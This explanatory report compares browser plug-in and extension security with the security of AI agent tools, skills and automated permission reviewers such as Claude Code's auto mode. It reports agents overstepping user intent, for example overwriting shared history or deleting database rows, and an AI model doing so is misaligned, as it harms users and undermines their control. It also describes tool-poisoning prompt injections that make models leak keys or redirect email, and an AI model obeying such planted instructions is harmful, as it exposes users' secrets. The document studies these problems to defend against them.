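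The experts knew of very few controls written to do harm and worried more about attackers misusing legitimate ones. Hopwood's example was IntraApp, a signed control that let office workers start programs by clicking icons on an internal web page. It was designed to load its list of programs from the location the page gave it, so an attacker's page could load the same control with a different list, show a harmless-looking icon, and run a hostile program when the user clicked.

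An attacker could also serve an old version of a control that had a known flaw, because its signature stayed valid after the publisher fixed the bug. In 1997 Hopwood thought there was very little anyone could do about a control that attackers were exploiting. By the time of the workshop, Internet Explorer had a *kill bit*, a setting that stopped it from loading a particular control.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputed that signatures would even identify the culprit after an attack, as they were supposed to, according to Tech Monitor. If a disk is erased just after the user accepts one company's control, the cause might be another company's control installed three days earlier, and the evidence would be erased too.

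Internet Explorer also failed to remember refusals. Donnerhacke (1997) complained on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that anyone refusing Microsoft's controls had to do so every two seconds on Microsoft's own website. He concluded that every user had either settled for a lower security setting or accepted some controls by accident. He gave no figures, and "every" is surely too strong, but Akhawe and Felt's later data on repeated certificate warnings fit his complaint.

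Gary McGraw and Felten, in Securing Java's *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, noted that a single wrong answer could let a hostile control rewrite the computer's security settings so that all later attacks succeeded. They expected wrong answers to be common, since "users will pick dancing pigs every time" over security.

### Java's sandbox

Java programs in web pages, called applets, ran under the opposite policy. They could not open files and could contact only the server they came from. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) explains that these rules stopped applets from stealing or destroying files but also made it impossible to write a word processor as an applet. Java completely trusted programs on the user's disk and completely distrusted programs from the network, with no level in between.

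The sandbox also had a technical weakness. Java relied on checks in its own software to keep applets away from the rest of the program, instead of running them in a separate operating-system process. Wallach and his co-authors estimated that hardware protection would make programs like the ones they tested seven to nine times slower, because those programs crossed the boundary between trusted and untrusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time. But the software checks were complicated, and failures in them caused most breaches of Java's security, according to Felten's slides *Java Security*. Felten contrasted Java's risk, that hostile code breaks the sandbox, with ActiveX's, that the user trusts too many programs.

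Wallach and colleagues proposed combining signatures with limits. The publisher's identity would help decide which powers a program got, and Java would enforce the limits. A signed game, for example, might receive "typical game privileges", meaning some file access, full-screen graphics and a connection to the game's own server. This is better than either original policy because a mistake about the publisher no longer exposes the whole computer. Unlike a signature alone, the limits also protect users from honest programmers' bugs.

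### How browsers removed plug-ins

Plug-ins such as Flash had a similar problem to ActiveX controls. Chromium's 2008 sandbox did not cover them, because existing plug-ins expected the user's full privileges. Barth and colleagues note that Flash used the camera and microphone and wrote to the disk to update itself. Chromium had an experimental option to sandbox plug-ins, but it could stop them from updating. A user whose web pages ran in a sandbox could therefore still get malware through a bug in Flash.

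Google could hardly drop Flash, because 99.9% of Chrome users relied on it. The company spent two years working with Adobe to move Flash to a new interface that allowed a sandbox. Chromium Blog's *The road to safer, more stable, and flashier Flash* (2012) announced that the new version had reached all Chrome users on Windows, with a sandbox as strong as the one around web pages and about 20% fewer crashes.

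Most other plug-ins still used the old interface, NPAPI. By September 2013, only six of them were used by more than 5% of Chrome users in a month. Microsoft's Silverlight was the most used, at 15%. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) set out a plan to phase out support for these plug-ins. The Chrome Web Store immediately stopped accepting new extensions and apps that contained them. From January 2014, Chrome would block them on web pages by default, with temporary exceptions for the most popular. Google hoped to remove all support by the end of 2014 but did not do so until September 2015.

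The Java plug-in also had a bad reputation. Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, blamed it for half of all cyberattacks in 2012, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is finally killing off the Java browser plugin* (2016). Even if that figure is too high, users depend on the publisher to fix a sandbox quickly when attackers keep breaking it. Oracle, which by then owned Java, decided to retire the plug-in because browser makers were ending support for plug-ins.

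Flash lasted longest of the browser plug-ins. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reported in July 2017 that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. By then, Chrome required sites to ask permission before running Flash. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020 and blocked Flash content from running on 12 January 2021 (Adobe, 2021).

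Browser makers could remove plug-ins because they had built the common uses into the web. HTML5 handles video and audio, WebGL draws 3D graphics, and WebAssembly runs fast compiled code, all under the browser's own limits. Some companies still depended on ActiveX, so Microsoft kept it in Internet Explorer when it left it out of its Edge browser in 2015.

Agent makers could do the same with popular tools. If thousands of people install a stranger's program to let an agent read a calendar, the agent's maker or the calendar company can offer a narrower function of its own. Judging by Flash, this may take years, and it is worth confining the old tool in the meantime.

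### What extensions can do

Browser extensions add features such as spelling checkers, password managers and ad blockers. They use ordinary web languages and can't do everything an ActiveX control could. But a spelling checker has to read what the user types on every site, so the browser exempts it from the same-origin policy. A malicious extension with the same access can read the user's email.

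During installation, Chrome warns people about an extension's access with messages such as "Read and change all your data on all websites". The warning is accurate, but it appears for both good and bad extensions. Since 2018, users have also been able to limit an extension's access to chosen sites or to when they click it.

Google reviews extensions before listing them. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found that extensions containing malware had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days. That average covers only malware that someone eventually identified, and it doesn't measure what share the reviewers caught before publication.

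Chrome updates installed extensions automatically. If an update requires permissions that trigger a more serious warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. If the new code uses only permissions the extension already has, Chrome installs it without asking the user.

### The dispute over Manifest V3

An extension lists its permissions in a file called a manifest. Google proposed Manifest V3, a new set of rules for extensions, in 2018. For ordinary users, it finished switching off extensions built for the old rules in 2025.

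Under the new rules, an extension must include all its code in the package that Google reviews, instead of fetching some of it later from a server. Most extensions also lost the power to pause each web request and decide what to do with it. An ad blocker now gives Chrome a list of rules, such as to block requests to certain advertising servers, and Chrome applies them.

Google argued that an extension could block ads this way without handling all of a user's traffic. Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, replied that fixed rules couldn't reproduce everything his program did, and he offers a version with fewer features for Chrome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2021 that extensions could still watch requests even if they couldn't block them, so the change would do little to stop spyware. Critics also suspected Google's motives because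 it earns most of its money from advertising. Mozilla adopted much of Manifest V3 but kept the older blocking interface in Firefox.

*Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared ad blockers built for the old and new rules and found no significant loss of blocking under the new ones. This suggests that ordinary ad blocking still works, but it doesn't settle Hill's complaint about advanced features. Extensions published long after the store stopped accepting the old kind have still turned malicious, which supports the foundation's doubts about security.

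### When a publisher changes after installation

Cyberhaven sells software that helps companies prevent data leaks, partly through a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024, one of its employees received an email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store and threatened to remove the extension. A link in the email led to a genuine Google page that asked the employee to authorize an outside app. By accepting, the employee gave the attacker permission to publish updates to the extension. The attacker didn't need a password, and the authorization didn't trigger the employee's extra login protection.

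The attacker uploaded a version that stole data, including login cookies, and it passed Google's review. It was available for about 25 hours on 25 and 26 December, until Cyberhaven's staff noticed and replaced it. About 400,000 people used the extension, according to *The Ownership Transfer Blind Spot*, an article from the security company Spin.AI. Only browsers that updated during those hours received the hostile version, so the number of victims was probably smaller.

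An attacker can also buy an extension. QuickLens, which searched for images with Google Lens, went on sale two days after its publication in October 2025. It had about 7,000 users and a "featured" badge from the Chrome Web Store, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the listed owner changed on 1 February 2026 and that a malicious update followed on 17 February. The extension still worked as before, but it also removed security instructions that websites send to browsers, such as those not to display a page inside another site.

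Sometimes an extension's original publisher makes it malicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes a group that ran useful extensions for years before adding spyware. Five of them, with 300,000 users, behaved normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download and run new code every hour. One of the five, Clean Master, had earlier passed Google's checks, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025). Another of the group's extensions, WeTab, had 3 million downloads on Edge.

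A badge therefore records a past judgement about code that may since have changed. Koi Security, which investigates extensions, found the same problem in a separate campaign of 18 extensions with 2.3 million users. One was a working colour picker that also tracked its users. It had a verified badge, more than 800 reviews and a featured place in the store.

The number of installs is a poor guide to harm. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) described extensions with 13.4 million installs that sent people's searches through the operators' servers. Two months earlier, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described a much smaller group that stole login details and cryptocurrency. *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (TechSpot,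 2026) puts the number of people affected at 80,000. The extensions in this smaller group had been harmless until an update, according to *Installées depuis des mois* (Claessens, 2026).

### MCP servers and skills

People add abilities to agents mainly through MCP servers and skills. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. It may run on the publisher's computer or on the user's, where it can often do anything the user can. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it.

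The best-known hostile server is postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through a company called Postmark. An independent developer with no connection to Postmark had copied the company's code and published the result under a similar name on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Researchers at Koi reported in September 2025 that the first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

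The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were using it by assuming that a fifth of those downloads led to regular use, so the figure is little more than a guess. The emails could have included password resets and invoices. The server added the extra recipient after the agent had called the tool, so neither the agent nor the user would have seen anything unusual.

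OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers, became popular in early 2026. Its marketplace, ClawHub, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old upload a skill. In February, Koi's researchers checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from one campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency or video tools. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which on a Mac was a program that stole passwords. OpenClaw's developers later began scanning uploads with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs.

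Almost 12% of the marketplace was therefore malicious, but one group can raise that figure by uploading hundreds of near-copies. It doesn't show that 12% of installed skills were harmful. Larger surveys produce very different rates, depending on what they count:

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues (2025), *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* | 1,899 open-source MCP servers | 7.2% had ordinary security flaws, and 5.5% showed signs of "tool poisoning" |
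| Liu and colleagues (2026), *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | 26.1% had at least one vulnerability |
| Liu and colleagues (2026), *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 skills | 157 confirmed as malicious, or about 0.16% |

The 26.1% figure includes risky patterns in skills written without bad intent. A skill that reads a stored password to log in to the user's calendar can look much like one that steals it. The researchers identified the 157 malicious skills by running suspicious ones and checking what they did. This gives stronger evidence of bad intent but misses skills that do nothing harmful during the test. Someone choosing a skill is more likely to encounter careless code than theft, though theft is more serious.

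### Descriptions that the model obeys

Unlike an ActiveX control, which had to run before it could do damage, an agent's tool can do harm before anyone uses it, because its description is part of the prompt and can contain a prompt injection.

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this "tool poisoning" in April 2025. It made a tool that added two numbers, and in the tool's description it instructed the model to first read a private login key from the user's computer and pass its contents along with the numbers. The model was also instructed to give the user a friendly explanation of the arithmetic. Cursor, a code editor, showed the user a simplified view of the call that hid most of this, and the model sent the key.

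A description can also change how the model uses another publisher's tool. In another demonstration by Invariant Labs, a hostile server's tool description included an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address, and the model did so with a legitimate email tool from a different server. A reviewer of the email tool's code would have found nothing wrong. Nothing like the same-origin policy separated the two servers, because the descriptions of all an agent's tools usually sit together in one prompt.

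This makes review harder. Antivirus software can recognise known malware, but an instruction to "check the configuration file before sending" might be sound advice in one skill and part of a theft in another. A model can judge the instructions, but they may be written to mislead it too. Under the MCP standard, agents should not rely on labels describing a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, so the decision again depends on whether the publisher is trusted.

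### Which extension remedies carry over

Browser makers have five main remedies for a publisher who turns out to be careless or hostile. The table applies each to three of the cases above.

| Remedy | Cyberhaven's hijacked update | postmark-mcp's extra recipient | ClawHub's false prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps it out | Keeps it out if the user pinned an honest version | No help, since the first version was hostile |
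| Fresh consent when powers grow | No help if the extension already had the access | No help, since the tool could already send email | No help |
| Narrow access | Protects sites the extension can't reach | No help, since the copies left through Postmark | Helps only if the program runs inside the limits |
| Review before listing | Failed | npm doesn't review packages in advance | Could have caught many |
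| Remote removal | Shortens the attack | Would stop further copies | Too late for stolen passwords |

**Pinning versions** carries over well to software on the user's own computer. Many guides tell people to start an MCP server with a command that names no version, so a new release can run without the user choosing to install it. Naming the version prevents that, but the user also misses security fixes. Waiting several days is a reasonable compromise for most updates. It would have kept out Cyberhaven's malicious version, which was removed within about a day, but not the ShadyPanda extensions' spyware, which went unnoticed for much longer.

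Nobody can pin a server to one version if it runs on the publisher's computers. The agent's program can save a copy of the tool descriptions and stop if they change, as Invariant Labs recommended, but the publisher can change what a tool does without changing its description.

**Fresh consent** requires an enforced list of permissions. Chrome can detect when an extension requests more access because the extension can't exceed the permissions it has. A typical local MCP server already has all of the user's access, so it never needs to request more. Before asking for fresh consent, an agent maker would have to run each server in a sandbox that limits it to a declared list of folders and internet addresses. Asking users again would then be worthwhile, because the requests would be rare and would concern real changes. For skills, the list should also cover new instructions, because a change to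 the text can matter as much as a change to the code.

**Narrow access** is the remedy most worth copying, even though it fails in the postmark-mcp column. Most tools need access to far less than the whole computer. A server that converts spreadsheets, for example, doesn't need a login key or an internet connection. For email, the limit has to apply where the message is sent. Postmark, or a program between the tool and Postmark, could refuse any recipient the user hadn't approved, including hidden ones. Limits should also cover what a tool puts into the prompt. An agent that handles private mail could load only the mail tool's description, so that a calculator tool written by a stranger can't influence it.

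**Review** helps find crude and repeated attacks, such as the 335 related skills on ClawHub. Reviewers should check every update and change of owner, since the owner's name on QuickLens changed 16 days before the attack. But the extension stores employ reviewers and still approved many of the hostile updates described here, so a tool should never get wider powers because it passed review.

**Remote removal** requires someone who can switch the tool off. Google can disable an extension in every copy of Chrome, but when a package is removed from npm or a skill from ClawHub, installed copies keep working. The agent's maker is better placed to act than these registries, because its program starts the tools and could check each one against a list of known malicious tools. This would give the company considerable power over other people's software, so it should tell users what it has blocked and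 why. It should also tell them what the tool could access, because someone who used postmark-mcp has to replace every password and key that went out in an email.

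## Automated decisions: software that answers permission requests

Browser users and agent users both faced more permission requests than they could usefully answer, so the makers of both products handed some of the answers to software. The software can decide in three ways:

- **Fixed rules** give the same answer whenever the same conditions hold. Chrome's blocklist of security keys is an example.
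- **Predictions** estimate what this particular user would choose, usually from their past choices.
- **Judgements** assess whether an action is safe, or whether it serves the user's request.

Suppose a developer has approved every shell command for a month, and the agent now proposes one that uploads a file of passwords to an unfamiliar address. Software that predicts the developer's answer would favour allowing it, because the developer probably would. Software that judges whether the command is dangerous could block it. A rule against contacting unfamiliar addresses would block it whatever the file contained.

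### How Chrome predicts a refusal

Chrome's early rules for quietening notification prompts reached few people. The list of unpopular sites covered 1% to 3% of requests, and the rule about three refusals in a row applied to 14% of users. Harbach and colleagues describe the machine-learning model that replaced the three-refusals rule and also handles location requests. It runs on the user's own device and uses only a few facts:

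- whether the site wants to send notifications or read the location
- how often the user allowed, blocked, closed or ignored prompts in the past 28 days
- how many ordinary prompts the user saw in that time
- whether the user clicked or typed in the five seconds before the request
- whether the device is a computer or a phone

Chrome uses the model only if the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in those 28 days. If the model predicts that the user is very unlikely to agree, Chrome shows the quieter prompt. Chrome ignores the prediction for a small share of requests so that Google keeps collecting data on how people respond to ordinary prompts.

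Google checked the results on more than 20 million requests that desktop users received in June 2023. The model handled 43% of notification requests and 24% of location requests. It quietened 96% of the notification requests it handled, and users allowed about 1% of those.

That 1% probably understates the model's mistakes, because a user who wanted notifications might not have noticed the quieter prompt. In one part of Google's survey about this prompt, 25% of people said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request Chrome had just quietened, but only 40% picked a useful first step for allowing it. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people don't always act on their stated intentions. Some may also have wanted to allow the request but not known how.

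The model makes some errors because it doesn't use data on how other people respond to a site. On 15 popular sites that Google examined, even people who refuse most requests were more likely than usual to agree. So the model can hide a request the user would have welcomed, such as one from a messaging service.

Wrongly quietening a permission request does little harm. Google trained its model so that at most 5% of the requests it quietened would come from sites the user wanted to allow. Those users might miss some messages or have to find the control in the address bar, but they wouldn't grant anything by accident, because the model can make a prompt less conspicuous but can't approve it. Software that approves an agent's actions lacks this protection, and one wrong approval can let the agent delete a database.

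### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The agent in Chrome has a planning model that chooses each action. This model reads web pages, so a hidden instruction on a page can mislead it. As Parker explains, Google added the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or vetoes each action before the browser carries it out.

The critic receives information about the action the planning model proposes but no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't pass instructions to it directly. If the user asked for a T-shirt, the critic should approve adding one to the basket but veto opening the user's mailbox and send feedback to the planning model. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can return control to the user.

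Hiding the page also limits what the critic can detect. For example, it may not be able to distinguish adding a counterfeit shirt to the basket from adding a genuine one. Google's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can assess the design but not how often the critic is right.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic has published more about the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic describes three routes for an action:

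1. Reading and searching files go ahead without review, as does anything covered by a narrow rule that the user has written.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

Auto mode does not apply very broad standing rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without review.

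The reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it goes over the same information again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and the places the user trusts, which by default include only the project's own repository.

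The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where most prompt injections would arrive. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

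Anthropic also added "hard denies" to auto mode, which block actions such as sending secrets to an outside address even when the user asks for them. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Nine misses in 52

In March 2026 Anthropic published the reviewer's error rates on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
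| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms. The quick check alone would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, while the full reviewer blocked 40. But the number of missed overreaching actions rose from about three to about nine.

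The published rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. Even a random sample of this size would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%, which is from half the published figure to nearly twice it. These cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreaching actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the quick check, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

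In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, a reviewer with Anthropic's rates would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be false alarms, which is tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to continue. The two dangerous actions that got through would matter more, and the user might not know about them until something broke.

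In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit Claude to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

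Anthropic says the 17% is a big improvement for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who examines every action carefully. The trial of 1,053 testers suggests that few people examine actions that carefully.

### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic then had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the reviewer for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, according to results published in August.

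That total includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. Apollo also tested the improved reviewer on a separate set that it never shared with Anthropic. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks in that set that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 17% came from 52 cases in which an agent was trying to help.

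Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the reviewer could make little difference in this test. Attempts succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer on. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

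In flagged real sessions, serious unrequested harm was rarer in auto mode than under manual approval, but this comparison depended on another model's scores. That model scored each session's harm from 0 to 10, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of 7 or above. The gap between the two modes appeared at every level Anthropic tested. But if the grading model tends to overlook the same things as the reviewer, it would undercount the harm in auto mode sessions.

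### Predicting what a user would share

Auto mode's reviewer applies much the same safety standard to everyone, but people differ in what they are willing to share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could predict an individual's choices.

Researchers asked 205 people in the United States to each train an imaginary assistant. In 20 scenarios, such as booking a trip, participants chose whether the assistant could share particular pieces of data. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no that applied only to that occasion. They answered "always" most often for entertainment (55.6%) and least often for finance (22.2%).

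The predictor combines two methods. The first finds people with similar past choices and recommends what they chose. The second gives a language model the user's past decisions, some personal details and the more reliable recommendations from the first method. The model then predicts "allow" or "deny" with a confidence level.

It was right 85.1% of the time. On its most confident predictions it reached 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of the requests. For 1,000 requests like those in the study, the choice looks like this:

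| | Software answers every request | Software answers only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the software answers | 1,000 | 259 |
| Wrong answers | About 150 | About 15 |
| Requests left to the user | 0 | 741 |

About 47 of the 150 wrong answers in the middle column would share data that the user wanted to withhold, and the rest would withhold data that the user was willing to share. The stricter setting prevents most of these errors, but the user would still have to answer about three-quarters of the requests.

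People allowed sharing in 69% of the decisions used for testing, so a program that always said "allow" would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the predictor. That program would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. With no record of the user's past decisions, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, but including past decisions from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

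The predictor was tested on an easier task than it would face in daily use. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up fewer than half of all answers. They left out decisions that people wanted to reconsider next time, which are likely to be harder to predict. Accuracy also varied between users, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth.

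Software that perfectly predicts a user's answer can still make a bad decision. Some scenarios included data that the task didn't need. When participants believed that such data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A predictor that learned from those answers would repeat the mistake for them, and they would no longer see the request.

### Six designs in Janus

A permission system can leave every decision to the user, make every decision itself or do something in between. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system for comparing these options and uses it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the requests.

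The users' answers were critical and could greatly improve privacy and security. AI help could reduce the mental effort of answering. But the results also depended on how the simulated users behaved, including whether they grew tired of answering, and no design was best in every situation.

One of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that in Janus's tests, a rule that suited one case might not suit a later one. For example, if a user lets an agent send their address to a courier and the assistant extends this to any delivery company, the rule might also cover a scammer who claims to have a parcel.

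Brigham and colleagues give an example of a decision that software may be unable to make well. Someone emails the user's agent and asks for the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger, and a better model wouldn't help if nothing it can read shows which.

Janus used simulated users, so it can show how a design performs if people behave in a certain way, but not how often they behave that way. Its finding that user input helps is compatible with the trial of 1,053 testers, who rarely refused a dangerous command, because the protection depends on how attentive the user is.

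### Rules written for each task

Supporters of fixed rules value predictability. A user or administrator can read a rule and work out what it will block, and text on a hostile web page can't change the rule. But someone has to write the rule precisely enough to allow what the task needs and nothing else. A model that reviews requests can handle cases nobody foresaw, but it can also make mistakes that users don't see.

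CaMeL and Progent are research systems designed to offer the precision of rules without making the user write them. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any untrusted content. CaMeL then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against fixed policies. In Progent, a model writes a list of permitted tools for each task, with limits on how the agent may use them. Ordinary code enforces the list, and Progent can update it as the agent gets more information.

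*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared both with other systems on 97 simulated tasks in banking, office work, travel and workplace chat. In one task, the agent had to read a landlord's notice raising the rent by 100 and change the standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200.

Progent's rules allowed the correct payment, but also an incorrect one of 0.01. CaMeL refused the correct payment, probably because the amount came from a document that someone other than the user had written. Auto mode and the predictor built by Wu and colleagues handled both payments correctly.

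The researchers then offered each system thousands of actions that the tasks did not need, and calculated how many it would allow. They weighted the actions by potential harm, so that an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as reading some of the user's own data. They also counted legitimate steps that each system refused. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or made the decisions:

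| System | Unneeded power left open | Planted attacks it would allow | Legitimate steps refused | Tasks completed without it and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 41.5% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 22.7% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 30.9% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' predictor | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 8.8% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 1.3% to 2.5% | 92.4%, 89.0% |

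The first four systems are too close in the second column to rank, because their margins of error overlap. Auto mode clearly left more open, though Sharma and colleagues could score it only on the actions its agent agreed to propose. Its reviewer also looks mainly for danger, so it has little reason to block a harmless look at an account balance, even if the task doesn't require one. But it would also have allowed about 13% of the planted attacks, which were dangerous. An attack in this column would succeed only if the agent also followed the attacker's instructions.

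CaMeL would have allowed the fewest attacks, but the agent completed 21 fewer of the 97 tasks with it. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent completed only four fewer, so the loss depends heavily on the model. Progent didn't reduce the number of tasks completed with Sonnet 5, even though it refused almost a quarter of the legitimate steps. An agent can often do its steps in another order, so a refusal doesn't always end the task. Updating the rules during a task also helped. Without the updates, Progent would have left 16.1% of the unneeded power available.

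Wu and colleagues' predictor did well in this test without any record of a user's choices. It was only judging one action at a time, so the result provides little evidence of how well it predicts individual preferences.

The test also weakens the claim that rules are predictable. A program enforces rules consistently once a model has written them, but the model didn't always write the same rules when the researchers repeated the test with identical requests. Two runs agreed on 92.5% to 95.3% of decisions for Progent, 95.4% to 95.9% for auto mode, and at least 96.8% for CaMeL. Written rules still have the advantage that a user can read them before the work starts.

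Rules can be much better when someone knows exactly what a task requires. A list of the exact actions for each task, written from the answer key, left the agent with only 0.2% of the unneeded power. A list that named the required tools but didn't limit how the agent used them left it with 35.5%. Most users can't supply the exact list, because they use an agent partly to avoid working out every step.

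### Telling the reviewer the rules

Users may be able to help a reviewer without listing every step. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the reviewers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 tasks with deliberately vague requests. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. It didn't specify whose files, but the benchmark's rules allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

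The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that broke such rules. These rates are much higher than the 17% Anthropic reported, but the tests differ. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read, so the reviewer would have had to guess it.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request that gave the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to one component. They submitted the same actions again:

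| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20% to 26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Better information let the reviewer here catch more bad actions while blocking fewer good ones. A stricter reviewer usually blocks more of both. Using a stronger model didn't have the same effect. It missed slightly more forbidden actions in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code it missed fewer, but only because it refused to complete the second stage of the review, and Claude Code treats that refusal as a block.

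The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When the researchers ran all the tasks again from the beginning, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks correctly, up from 25%.

The researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were complete and correct. A real user might forget a limit or get one wrong. The samples are also small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code. Its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 in three rounds.

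### Combining rules, a reviewer and a person

These results support using all three together, because each can cover a different weakness:

| Who decides | What to leave to them | How they are likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user, before work starts | What the task covers | Forgetting a limit |
| A fixed rule | Limits that a program can check, such as who owns a file | Nobody wrote the rule, or it blocks necessary work |
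| A model reviewer | Whether an action inside those limits fits the request | Treating a vague request as consent |
| The user, during the work | Rare actions that are hard to undo or depend on private knowledge | Approving without reading |

A second check of the same kind helps less than one of a different kind. Two model reviewers might both interpret "clean up" as permission to delete, but a rule that protects other people's files applies regardless of how the request is interpreted.

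Rules can also make up for information a reviewer can't see. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number. In one part of the study by Yang and colleagues, reviewers who were told the limits but couldn't see the results of earlier tool calls approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations. When they could read the results, which showed who owned each job, they approved 4%. Anthropic hides such results because they can contain prompt injections. A fixed program could look up the job's owner and refuse to cancel jobs belonging to anyone but the user, so the reviewer wouldn't have to read the untrusted text.

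The final decision also has to respect the limits. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them. For nearly all of those 16, its reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A rule that blocks any action outside the stated limits, whatever its risk, would have stopped all 16.

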